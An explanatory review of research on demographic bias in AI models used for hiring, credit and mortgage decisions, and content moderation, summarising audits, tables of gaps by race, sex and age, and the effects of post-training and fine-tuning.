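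The average change for race came mostly from two models in which post-training clearly reduced discrimination. Before post-training, Gemma 3 penalised Black names by 7.1 points and Granite 4 by 6.5. Afterwards, Gemma 3 had almost no gap, and Granite 4 favoured Black names by 1 point. Without these two models, the average change is close to zero. Much of the change for sex came from one model, Nemotron Nano 3, whose preference for women's names grew from 3.3 points to 9.8.

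Bone and colleagues also tested Olmo at several stages of post-training. The age gap was 5.1 points in the pretrained model, 10.1 points after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and 9.3 points at the end, after training on preferences and on tasks with checkable answers. Supervised fine-tuning also gave the largest improvement in matching applicants' qualifications to the vacancy, so a developer could not drop it without losing that improvement. The comparison covers only one model, however, and the pretrained version was Olmo 3 while the later ones were Olmo 3.1.

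The age gap may partly reflect how the researchers signalled age. The older and younger versions of an applicant had the same job title and skills. A model that uses more of the detail in a profile might treat a 1991 graduate as having had a slower career than a recent graduate with the same title, or treat the older person's degree as out of date. Either would still put older applicants at a disadvantage, but would help explain why the gap grew as the models became better at comparing qualifications.

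### Rejection by many employers

An applicant whom one employer treats unfairly can usually apply to another. In a field experiment with large US employers, Black applicants received fewer callbacks on average, but Bone and colleagues note that discrimination varied greatly between employers. If employers used models with the same biases, applicants would have less chance of finding a fairer employer.

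Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models called the applicant back less than half the time. The share of applicants excluded rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% afterwards, when it was 20.1% among older applicants and 14.5% among younger ones. Across combinations of race, sex and age, the rate ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% before post-training and from 12.2% to 21.7% afterwards.

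Most of the overall rise came from agreement about qualifications. The average correlation between two models' decisions, leaving aside the effects of demographic traits, rose by 0.38, while the correlation between their biases rose by only 0.09. Some agreement is desirable. Ten models choosing independently at random would exclude about 1% of applicants by this definition, while ten perfect judges would exclude about half, because every comparison has a loser. The 17.3% therefore does not by itself measure unfairness. The difference between older and younger applicants is better evidence, because the researchers tested the same applicants with both an older and a younger age.

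The measure may also exaggerate how often an applicant would be rejected everywhere. All ten models compared the applicant with the same rival for the same vacancy, whereas a real applicant faces different competitors at each company. The results also depend on the task. When the models instead rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion rates rose from below 1% to between 47% and 55%, depending on the group. The change in age bias was only 0.075 points on the rating scale.

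Bone and colleagues suggest that companies create their own post-training data instead of all relying on the same public datasets. This might make it less likely that every employer rejects the same people. But an employer that created this data from its own past decisions could replace a shared bias with one of its own.

### A racial gap that reversed

Gao and colleagues compared older and newer models rather than the same model before and after post-training. In their paired audit, only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured White names, by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, four had no significant racial gap and nine favoured Black names, although the evidence for two of those nine was weak.

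The direction of the bias also changed for sex. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women. In the table of examples, positive figures mean the model favoured White or male names, and negative figures mean it favoured Black or female names.

| Model | Release | Racial gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
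| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Across the three GPT models, the preference shifted from White and male names, to Black and female names, to no clear preference. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected the bias from pretraining and then became more precise. They cannot confirm this because they didn't test any model before post-training. Newer models also differ from older ones in their pretraining text and size, and GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023. Bone and colleagues' results offer some support, since post-training removed large penalties for Black names in two models, but it had no similar effect in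 most of the others.

Names can affect decisions about individual applicants even when the gap between races is near zero. GPT-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, gave different answers to two applicants with identical qualifications in 2,803 of 24,024 pairs, or about 12%. It accepted only the applicant with the White name in 1,382 of these pairs and only the one with the Black name in 1,421, so neither race gained much overall.

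Some of this may be general instability. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job advertisement. When they changed the race or sex that a name suggested, résumés in the top five dropped out almost half the time. But changing to another name from the same group, adding typing errors or removing line breaks sometimes had a comparable effect. The favoured group also varied by model, with White women most often leading the top results in one and White men in another.

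### How the tests differ

The audit of stated traits, Bone and colleagues' experiment and Gao and colleagues' paired audit seem to give three different results for gender and race, but much of the difference comes from how they were designed. The table's first two results columns show how many points more often a post-trained model chose an applicant if the applicant was female or Black. For the audit of stated traits, these figures assume an otherwise equal rival.

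| | Audit of stated traits | Bone and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Gender, race and disability, stated on the résumé | Names and graduation years | Names |
| Task | Choose one of two | Choose one of two | Accept or reject one |
| Comparison | Before and after post-training | Before and after post-training | Older and newer models |
| Female applicants | +3.2 | +3.1 | From −1.9 to +5.8, depending on the model |
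| Black applicants | +2.4 | +1.2 | From −2.1 to +3.0, depending on the model |

The two experiments that tested pretrained models found nearly the same advantage for women after post-training. Before post-training, the advantage was already 2 points in Bone and colleagues' models, but only 0.6 points in the other audit. Post-training therefore increased it by about 55% in one experiment and 396% in the other, which makes the percentages a poor way to compare these studies.

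There is no similar conflict over disability or age, because only one of the three papers covers each. The results for both groups could be right, and a model that is fair to women and Black applicants could still be unfair to older or disabled ones.

Even a slight preference can lead to a rejection when a model must choose between two people, whereas a model that considers one person at a time can accept both, as GPT-3.5-turbo usually did. To test how much this matters, Castleman and colleagues gave nine post-trained models pairs of equally qualified applicants. When the models had to choose, they picked White men least often, although GPT-5 was nearly even. Most models still picked someone in more than 10% of pairs when they could decline to choose.

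The models generally did so more often when an award or a professional association revealed the applicant's race or gender than when only a name suggested it. With these signals, the models chose White men over an equal rival in 14% of comparisons, and members of the other groups in an average of 24%. Stated traits may therefore produce stronger preferences than names. Tests that state race may overestimate the effect on real applicants, who seldom state it on a résumé, though many do list associations and awards.

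The wording of the job advertisement can also change which group scores higher. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small models to act as recruiters and rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate. Women scored an average of 6.72 and men 6.85 when the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive". With words such as "collaborative" and "supportive", women scored 7.53 and men 7.11.

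The researchers also compared advertisements that welcomed underrepresented groups with ones that asked for "cultural fit" and a polished style.

| Candidate | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the "cultural fit" wording as a penalty for candidates who are not White, because those candidates' scores fell furthest. But White candidates still had the lowest average, so the wording removed most of the other groups' advantage without reversing it. The order did reverse when the models played job seekers and rated their interest. They gave higher ratings as Black job seekers than as White ones under the inclusive wording (8.48 against 8.11), but lower ratings under the "cultural fit" wording (6.88 against 7.42).

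A model may even favour women in one decision and men in another. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini was more likely to offer women a telephone interview. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked the same model and four others to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Each résumé had male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. GPT-4o-mini estimated $899 more for the male version on average. All five models gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

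Adjectives as well as names contributed to the salary gap. The male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe men and women. Keita and colleagues repeated the test on 300 résumés with identical adjectives. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. An employer that found no bias against women in its shortlists might therefore still offer them less money.

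### Why favouring a disadvantaged group is unequal treatment

Some people may welcome a model that favours Black applicants or women, since human employers have often done the opposite. In one field experiment with more than 83,000 applications, employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names. A model with an equal preference for Black applicants might appear to offset this.

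A preference for Black applicants would offset discrimination elsewhere only in the group averages. The two applicants in Gao and colleagues' test differ only in name, so if the model accepts only the Black applicant, the White applicant loses an interview because of a name, just as the Black applicant would have with GPT-3.5-turbo. The White applicant may never have benefited from discrimination elsewhere, and the Black applicant who gains may not be the one another employer rejected. Gao and colleagues conclude that a systematic preference in either direction fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. Kitahara and Yamaguchi add that rules on adverse impact apply whichever group benefits.

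An employer that deliberately adopts a policy to recruit more people from a particular group can explain the policy, limit it and check whether it worked. It can't do this with a preference that arises by accident in post-training. That preference can vary with the model, the task and the wording of an advertisement, and the employer may not know it exists. Such a preference is also a poor remedy for disadvantage if the same training makes a model less likely to choose disabled or older people.

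A reversal can also mislead an auditor. Suppose an employer's past decisions favoured group A by 10 points and its model favours group B by 10. BiasAmp, which compares a model's decisions with its training labels, gives a score of −0.10. This looks like a large reduction in bias, although the gap is as wide as before. Averaging across models can also hide bias. GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap of +2.12 points and Llama-3.1-8B's gap of −3.01 average to about −0.4, which makes both models look nearly fair when neither is. An auditor should report the direction and size of each model's gap separately.

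### Fine-tuning on an employer's own decisions

All the language-model audits described here test the general models that developers supply. No published study appears to have fine-tuned a language model on an employer's real past hiring decisions and then compared its choices with those of both the starting model and the employer. This gap is serious because biased records would affect applicants most directly through a model trained this way.

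The closest studies do not directly test how fine-tuning on past hiring decisions affects discrimination. In *Foundation Models at Work* (2025), Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues fine-tuned a model to rewrite job advertisements so that a recommendation system would match them with a more diverse set of candidates. They tested it on a public dataset and a real hiring platform. The training rewarded better results from the recommendation system and did not use past hiring decisions as the correct answers. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared general language models with a model made specifically for hiring and found significant demographic biases in the general ones. That comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the models differ in other ways. LinkedIn's search model learned mostly from job seekers' clicks and applications rather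 than employers' choices.

Real hiring records are hard to obtain because employers have commercial and legal reasons to keep them private. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues collected real résumés through social media but used them as examples for generating artificial ones, partly to protect people's privacy. Castleman and colleagues point out that past hires are also an unreliable standard, because human recruiters make biased and mistaken decisions.

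To avoid the problem, Castleman and colleagues constructed pairs of résumés in which one applicant had all of the other's relevant qualifications plus one to three more. This made the correct choice clear without any hiring records. When the applicants differed by one qualification, GPT-5 chose the better one in 83–90% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini in only 50–59%. Most errors were refusals to choose rather than choices of the weaker applicant. An employer could run this test before and after fine-tuning to check whether its model had become better at judging qualifications or had only learned to imitate the employer's managers.

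Evidence from other tasks suggests that fine-tuning on thousands of an employer's decisions could outweigh the preferences left by post-training. Steed and colleagues found that the fine-tuning data mattered far more than the pretrained model when a small model learned to classify biographies. Suppose a model favours women by 3 points before fine-tuning, and the employer's managers favoured men by 10. If the fine-tuned model favours men by 6, it has moved 9 points against women, although the gap has widened by only 3.

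## Lending: what tuning on financial data does to credit decisions

Lenders have better evidence than most employers about whether their past decisions were right, because they can see which borrowers repaid. A lender can therefore fine-tune a model on repayments instead of its staff's approvals. But repayment records also have gaps. Researchers have seldom compared a model's credit decisions before and after fine-tuning.

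### Approvals and repayments as training labels

A lender decides on every application, but only approved applicants can repay or default. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups, and all 200 look equally good on paper. In each group, 80 applicants would repay if approved. Loan officers also interview the applicants, and they hold group B to a higher standard.

| | Group A | Group B |
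|---|---|---|
| Would repay, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Approved | 70 | 50 |
| Repaid, out of those approved | 60 (86%) | 46 (92%) |

If a proxy such as a postcode reveals an applicant's group, a model fine-tuned on the approvals will learn that applicants in B are weaker. A model fine-tuned on the repayments will learn that they are stronger, because the officers approved only the most convincing applicants in B. Both models are wrong, since the two groups are equally likely to repay.

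Missing outcomes can also work against group B. If the officers refused every self-employed applicant in group B, the records contain no repayments from them, and the model has to rely on other borrowers or on associations from pretraining. Repayment also depends partly on the loan's terms. If the lender charged group B higher interest rates, the larger instalments may have caused some of the defaults the model learns from.

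Research datasets do not always distinguish approvals from repayments. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether loan applicants in Germany, Ghana and the United States were likely to repay. But in the Ghanaian data, the answer scored as correct is whether the applicant was granted the amount requested. A model's refusal therefore doesn't count as a mistake in either accuracy or the equal-opportunity gap if the bank also refused.

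### Two finance-tuned models

Azime and colleagues tested ten models, including two versions of FinMA, which its developers had fine-tuned on financial tasks. The table shows some of their results, in percentage points. Positive figures mean the model favoured men. The last two rows are for a conventional classifier trained on the same data and for random guessing.

| Model | Germany, selection rate | Germany, equal opportunity | Ghana, equal opportunity | US, equal opportunity |
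|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinMA-7B-full | 13 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| FinMA-7B-NLP | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, post-trained | −1 | −2 | 2 | 17 |
| Logistic regression | −3 | −8 | 5 | −1 |
| Random guessing | 15 | 38 | −3 | 35 |

FinMA-7B-full had the largest gaps of any language model on the German data and the largest equal-opportunity gap on the Ghanaian data. Azime and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on financial data could amplify historical gender bias. Their experiment cannot establish this, because they did not test the model FinMA was fine-tuned from. The gaps may already have existed in that model, and fine-tuning may even have narrowed them.

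The figures are also imprecise. The German test set had only 200 applicants, and random guessing produced a wider gap than FinMA did. The gaps also changed when the same applicants' details appeared in a different format, such as a list or an ordinary sentence.

The gaps of zero are not reassuring either, because many of the models approved or refused nearly everyone when the prompt contained no examples. In the US data, the loan's reference number influenced most of the decisions the researchers examined, so some of the models were hardly assessing credit.

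The study tested four Llama and Gemma models before and after general post-training. Across the three countries, the equal-opportunity gap widened in five of the 12 comparisons, narrowed in three and stayed the same size in four. It widened for all four models on the US data. The largest change was in Gemma 2 9B, which went from favouring women by 11 points to favouring men by 13. The test sets are too small for these results to show a reliable direction.

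In an earlier project, Feng, Dai and colleagues (2023) built CALM, a model specifically for credit and risk, which they describe in *Empowering Many, Biasing a Few*. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2's chat version on about 45,000 examples from six datasets covering credit scoring, fraud, bankruptcy and insurance claims. Before training, they compared how often each group had the favourable label in the three datasets that recorded sex, age or foreign status. The rates were nearly equal except for foreign workers in the German credit data.

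Feng and colleagues warn of a notable risk of bias in the models' decisions despite these fairly balanced labels. But they compared CALM's bias only with that of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Measuring the bias of Llama 2, which they included in their accuracy tests, would have shown whether fine-tuning made the difference.

The accuracy results show how fine-tuning could create a gap between groups even when the labels are balanced between them. In one fraud dataset, about 6% of cases were fraudulent. Llama 2 was right 91% of the time, but its answers were almost unrelated to which cases were fraudulent. To help CALM recognise fraud, the researchers repeated the rare examples until they made up a third of the training data. CALM's answers were more informative, but its accuracy fell to 51%. Even if it missed every fraud, it must have wrongly flagged honest customers in at least 42 of every 100 cases.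 If such errors fell more heavily on women or older people, fine-tuning would have created an inequality that was not in the labels.

Li and colleagues compared a model with its fine-tuned version on payment defaults and found that the gap in selection rates narrowed between sexes but widened between age groups. People can default only on credit they already have, so those records contain no refused applicants. The researchers also ran each test three times on the same test set, which does not show how much the gaps would vary if they trained the model again. Arzaghi and colleagues' credit experiment compared fine-tuned models with one another, so it does not show how fine-tuning changed the gaps relative to the original model.

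### Mortgage decisions by general models

Audits of models without any credit training show what a lender might be starting from. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining two races with three credit scores. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now old, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. They then estimated

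approval = β₁(credit score) + β₂(Black) + loan effect

The loan effect controls for everything the six versions share, such as income and loan size. The estimate for β₂ was −0.085, so the model was 8.5 percentage points less likely to approve a loan when the application described the applicant as Black rather than white. A 61-point rise in credit score increased approvals by 4.3 percentage points. Being described as Black therefore had about the same effect as a 120-point drop in credit score (0.085 / 0.043 × 61). The introduction to the August 2025 version of the paper gives a lower equivalent of about 52 points.

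The model also recommended interest rates 35 basis points (0.35 percentage points) higher for Black applicants. Both gaps were wider for riskier applicants. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 points and the interest gap was 47 basis points. That interest gap would add about $35,700 to the cost of an average mortgage over 30 years.

The test stated each applicant's race, which would be unusual in practice, but disparities also appeared when only a name or a city suggested it. Eight models from three developers showed similar patterns. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), reports that GPT-4 Turbo also approved 70-year-olds 1.6 percentage points less often than 30-year-olds and recommended interest rates 17 basis points higher for them. That version found no significant difference between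 men and women.

Differences in risk do not seem to justify the racial gap. Using approved mortgages with known repayment histories, Bowen and colleagues found that Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often. The model recommended substantially higher interest rates for Black borrowers when the application included race, but its recommendations showed no racial gap, after adjusting for credit risk, when race was left out.

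When the researchers told the model to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the interest gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points. A lender could add such an instruction at almost no cost, but it would have to repeat the test after fine-tuning, which might change how the model responds to the instruction.

Cook and Kazinnik (2024), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, suspect that instructions like this hide a bias without removing it. In the June 2025 version of their study, they tested five open models, none of them fine-tuned for credit, on 197 simulated mortgage applicants. They presented each applicant both as Black and as white. In another test, they replaced race with the name of a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where less than 1% of students are Black.

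To find where the models represented race, the researchers recorded the internal activity for pairs of sentences that differed only in the words "Black" and "white". They used the differences to calculate a direction that represented race, then measured how strongly each layer's activity matched it. In the Mistral model, the strongest matches for loan approvals were in the last few layers. For interest rates, some of the earliest layers matched as well. The names of the universities also produced a strong match, so the model associated them with race.

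The researchers then tried to correct the decisions by adding or subtracting some of this direction while the model ran. The table shows the results in basis points. In the first two columns of figures, a positive number means a higher rate for the Black applicant. The last column shows the average size of the gap when race was stated, regardless of which applicant it favored.

| Model | Race stated | University named | Size of gap before and after correction |
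|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 4 | 6.5 → 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32 | 16 | 32.4 → 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 14 | 1 | 14.0 → 3.9 |
| Command R | 23 | 12 | 23.5 → 12.8 |
| Command R+ | 16 | 12 | 17.6 → 12.0 |

When race was stated, four of the five models had a wider gap than the 6.5 basis points that earlier research found in real mortgage lending after similar adjustments. The university test is harder to interpret because almost all students at Brigham Young are Mormon, so the models may have responded to religion as well as race.

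Cook and Kazinnik report that the correction reduced the gap by about a third on average across all their tests. This is probably an overestimate, since they seem to have chosen the correction strength that worked best on the same applicants they used to measure the improvement. They also applied the correction to only one race at a time, so a lender that copied the method would have to know or guess each applicant's race and process applications differently based on it, which could be unlawful.

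### Equal approvals with race still encoded

Newer models can pass a paired audit and still represent race internally. Tripathy and Buckmann gave Gemma 3 12B, a post-trained Google model, 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a White applicant. Gemma approved 27.13% of applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names. The two decisions differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, so a gap as large as the one in GPT-4 Turbo is very unlikely.

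The researchers also compared the model's internal activity for the two applications in each pair. The average difference was close to zero at the start of the network and grew through almost every layer, then nearly vanished in the last. The difference was much smaller when both names in a pair suggested the same race, so changing the name alone did not explain it. Two other models, from the Qwen and Llama families, also gave equal approvals while the internal difference grew.

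A model could represent race without using it, so the researchers artificially strengthened the difference to see whether this affected decisions. This turned most of Gemma's approvals for applicants with White names into refusals, but hardly changed its decisions in the opposite direction. In Qwen, the effect was strongest for applicants with Black names. Llama's answers became incoherent, so the test showed little about that model. The researchers had to strengthen the difference many times over, so the results do not mean that an ordinary application would trigger the same response.

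The hidden information did not harm the applicants in the test, because they received equal decisions. But later changes to the model, including further fine-tuning, can bring the disparity back.

Tripathy and Buckmann also mention that the pretrained version of Gemma approved every application, whatever the credit score. Like GPT-3.5 on the German credit data, it would therefore be a poor baseline for judging how fine-tuning changes a gap between groups.

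### A lender that hides race and sex

All these experiments used language models on test data. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audits a working lender, a large US online platform that approves and prices personal loans automatically. The platform's risk model is not a fine-tuned language model, but it excludes race and sex, so it is a good test of that common remedy for bias.

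The researchers measured the return on 79,251 three-year loans from 2019. The return is the rate r at which the borrower's payments are worth as much as the amount lent:

amount lent = Σ Cₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

where Cₜ is the payment in period t. If the lender judges risk accurately, riskier borrowers pay higher interest, which makes up for their more frequent defaults, and returns should be similar across groups. A higher return from one group suggests that its members are paying too much for their risk.

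Comparing default rates alone could be misleading. Suppose a lender correctly approves everyone with less than a 10% risk of default. The approved borrowers might have an average risk of 3% in one group and 6% in another, so their default rates would differ even though the lender applied the same standard to both.

| Borrowers | Yearly return to the lender |
|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
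| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

Black borrowers and men therefore paid less relative to their risk than other borrowers did. The lender had not planned this, since it aimed for higher returns from riskier loans and its average targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest. The gaps remained when the researchers estimated what would have happened if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer, so differences in how people shop for loans do not explain the gaps.

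The most likely cause is the risk model. The platform did not share its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute model on the same information about applicants, leaving out race and sex. The substitute underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The platform's own prices suggest the same errors, because among borrowers paying the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

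A model can misjudge a group's credit risk even when its labels contain no prejudice. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have identical records, and 12 of the men and 8 of the women would default. A model that isn't given sex as an input will estimate a 10% risk for everyone. That is the correct average for all 200 people, but loans priced on it will charge the women too much for their actual risk and the men too little.

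When the researchers added race and sex to their substitute model, its estimates matched the actual default rates in every group. They calculated that using this model would raise approvals by 1.5 percentage points for women and lower them by 3 points for Black applicants, whose average interest rate would also rise by 0.8 points. More accurate pricing would therefore widen the racial gap in approvals. US law does not allow lenders to use race or sex in this way.

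The problem barely showed in overall accuracy. In pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the model without race and sex ranked the defaulter as riskier 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the model with them.

A language model fine-tuned on repayment data may infer a borrower's sex from proxies such as a name or spending habits. This could make its estimates of women's risk more accurate, or less accurate if it relied on stereotypes. Either way, it would be using sex indirectly, and the lender might not know.

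The findings for Black borrowers come from a platform that offered unsecured personal loans, and they may not apply to other kinds of credit. Bowen and colleagues found that Black and white mortgage borrowers had similar repayment. Coots and colleagues had to estimate race from surnames and addresses, and sex from first names, which may have made the disparities look smaller than they were.

Their test covers prices but not refusals. If a lender turned away half of its creditworthy Black applicants at random and priced the remaining loans correctly, the returns would be equal and the test would not detect the discrimination.

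## Content moderation: whose judgments the labels carry

A lender eventually learns which borrowers repaid, but when a platform removes a post, no later outcome shows whether it was right. Whether the post was offensive is a judgment, and the only evidence is what people think of it. A moderation model learns the reactions of the people who labelled its training data, and researchers usually test it against more labels of the same kind.

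### How a reaction becomes a rule

To make a moderation classifier, a developer collects posts, often by searching for slurs and swear words, and pays people to label each one as acceptable or not. If the annotators disagree, the developer usually uses the majority's label. The developer fine-tunes a model to predict the labels. The platform then sets a threshold and either removes posts that score above it or sends them to a moderator.

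*Opir* (2026) reports that most current safety classifiers are built on general language models. One of them, WildGuard, was trained on about 92,000 labelled examples in 13 risk categories. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), WildGuard's developers started from the Mistral 7B model, while Meta fine-tuned the first Llama Guard from Llama 2. These "guard models" mainly check chatbot conversations, but developers make them the same way as social media classifiers.

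Suppose most annotators do not speak a dialect and label many harmless posts written in it as offensive. The dialect's words and grammar then appear more often in posts labelled offensive than in posts labelled acceptable, so the model can reduce its training error by treating them as signs of offence. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, a Google-owned tool that scores the toxicity of text, gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, 95%.

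The name of a group can become a sign of offence in the same way, because hateful posts mention some groups often. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on posts labelled as hateful or not, then tested it on newspaper sentences that named a group but contained no hate. It wrongly flagged about 31% of them, although this figure varied widely between training runs. They then changed what the training minimised to

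L + α Σ φ(w)²

where L is the ordinary training error, φ(w) is how much the prediction changes when the group name w is deleted, and α sets the strength of the penalty. This cut the share of wrongly flagged sentences to about 16%.

The invented figures below track 1,000 posts in each of two dialects, A and B. Speakers of each dialect consider all the posts written in it inoffensive, but most of the annotators speak dialect A.

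| Out of 1,000 inoffensive posts | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators label as offensive | 20 | 100 |
| Classifier removes, of those | 15 | 90 |
| Classifier removes, of the rest | 30 | 110 |
| Total removed | 45 | 200 |

The true false-positive rates are 4.5% for dialect A and 20% for dialect B. An auditor who trusts the labels would calculate 3.1% (30 of 980) and 12.2% (110 of 900), and would count 90 of the 200 wrongful removals in dialect B as correct. The false-positive rates in the labels themselves differ by 8 points between the dialects, and the classifier widens that gap to 15.5 points.

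### Early evidence on African American English

Sap and colleagues studied two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. They used software to estimate which tweets were in African American English and which were in English more typical of white Americans, then trained a classifier on each collection. For each category, the table shows how often the classifiers flagged tweets that the annotators had not put in it.

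| Wrongly flagged as | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (first collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Abusive (second collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The classifiers introduced these errors, because each one is a prediction that differs from the annotators' label. The second classifier also made the opposite error more often in white-aligned English. It classified 30.5% of the tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam as normal, compared with 4.2% in African American English.

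The labels were skewed before any training. In the first collection, the correlation between African American English and the label "offensive" was 0.42. The published error rates also give a rough minimum for how common that label was. The classifier labelled 94.3% of the African American English tweets correctly and 5.7% incorrectly. It wrongly flagged 46.3% of the tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, so those tweets made up at most about 12% of the African American English tweets (5.7 / 46.3). Annotators had therefore labelled at least about 88% of the African American English tweets as offensive, compared with 77% of the whole collection.

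With labels like these, a model that picks the most likely answer will classify almost any ambiguous tweet in the dialect as offensive, and it will also look accurate. The classifier's overall accuracy was higher for African American English than for white-aligned English (87.5%), so an auditor who compared only accuracy might have concluded that it worked better for Black users.

The researchers who built the collection searched for tweets containing terms from a hate speech dictionary. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, explain that some of those terms are common in African American English, so the search picked up too many tweets in the dialect. The skew in the labels therefore does not prove that the annotators were prejudiced. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that a classifier may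 learn and amplify a link between the dialect and abuse even if every label is correct.

Sap and colleagues therefore tested annotators directly by asking new workers, three-quarters of whom were white, to judge 1,351 tweets. When workers saw only the text, they said 42.5% of the African American English tweets could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when workers were told the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. The tweets were the same, so a substantial part of the original labelling must have come from what the annotators did not know or consider.

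Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five collections, including the two that Sap and colleagues used, and ran them on millions of other tweets. One classifier flagged 17.3% of tweets by users of African American English as offensive, compared with 6.5% of tweets by users of white-aligned English, the widest gap among the classifiers. Nobody had labelled these tweets, so the figures are flagging rates, not error rates, and might partly reflect real differences in how often the two groups swear. When the researchers compared only tweets containing the same reclaimed racial slur, the gap narrowed, with the classifier flagging 41.8% of the tweets in African American English as offensive and 34.7% of the others. For hate speech the gap reversed, with the classifier flagging 57.8% of the tweets in African American English and 64.5% of the others.

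Neither study fine-tuned a language model. Davidson and colleagues deliberately used simple word-counting classifiers with no pretrained components, so the disparities they found must have come from the labelled tweets. Steed and colleagues later found that pretraining can also teach a model to treat a group's name as toxic.

### Language models fine-tuned for moderation

Newer studies of much larger models still find unequal flagging, but few isolate the effect of fine-tuning. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guard models, each with about 8 billion weights, on sentences from the web. The table shows the share of sentences each model flagged as unsafe, grouped by who the sentence mentioned.

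| Model | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

All these sentences had already triggered at least one of four simpler filters, including a list of sexual words, so the rates would be much lower for ordinary text. Some of the flags may also have been justified. For example, if the sentences about women in the test were more often sexual, a fair model would flag more of them. Two annotators who read a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 91.3% of the text that the guard models flagged, which suggests many of the flags were unnecessary. But both annotators were linguistics students, and the sample deliberately over-represented cases where the systems disagreed.

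Moderation quality also varies by language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) compared five open systems, including two current guard models, with individual native speakers in 11 languages. The test used pairs of similar sentences, one harmful and one harmless. The systems did worse than the speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew.

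The study, two of whose authors work for the safety company Tuteliq, also explains why false-positive rates alone can mislead. A system that cannot interpret a language may flag nothing in it, which gives a false-positive rate of zero but misses every threat. Similarly, raising the flagging threshold for a dialect restores harmless posts but also leaves up more abuse aimed at the dialect's speakers.

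Commercial services have both flagged harmless statements and missed hateful ones. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five of these services in 2024. Google's service flagged 385 statements in a set of 400 about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185. On a dataset whose hate speech was mostly indirect, Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Most of the companies did not disclose what kind of model they used, so these results cannot be attributed to fine-tuning.

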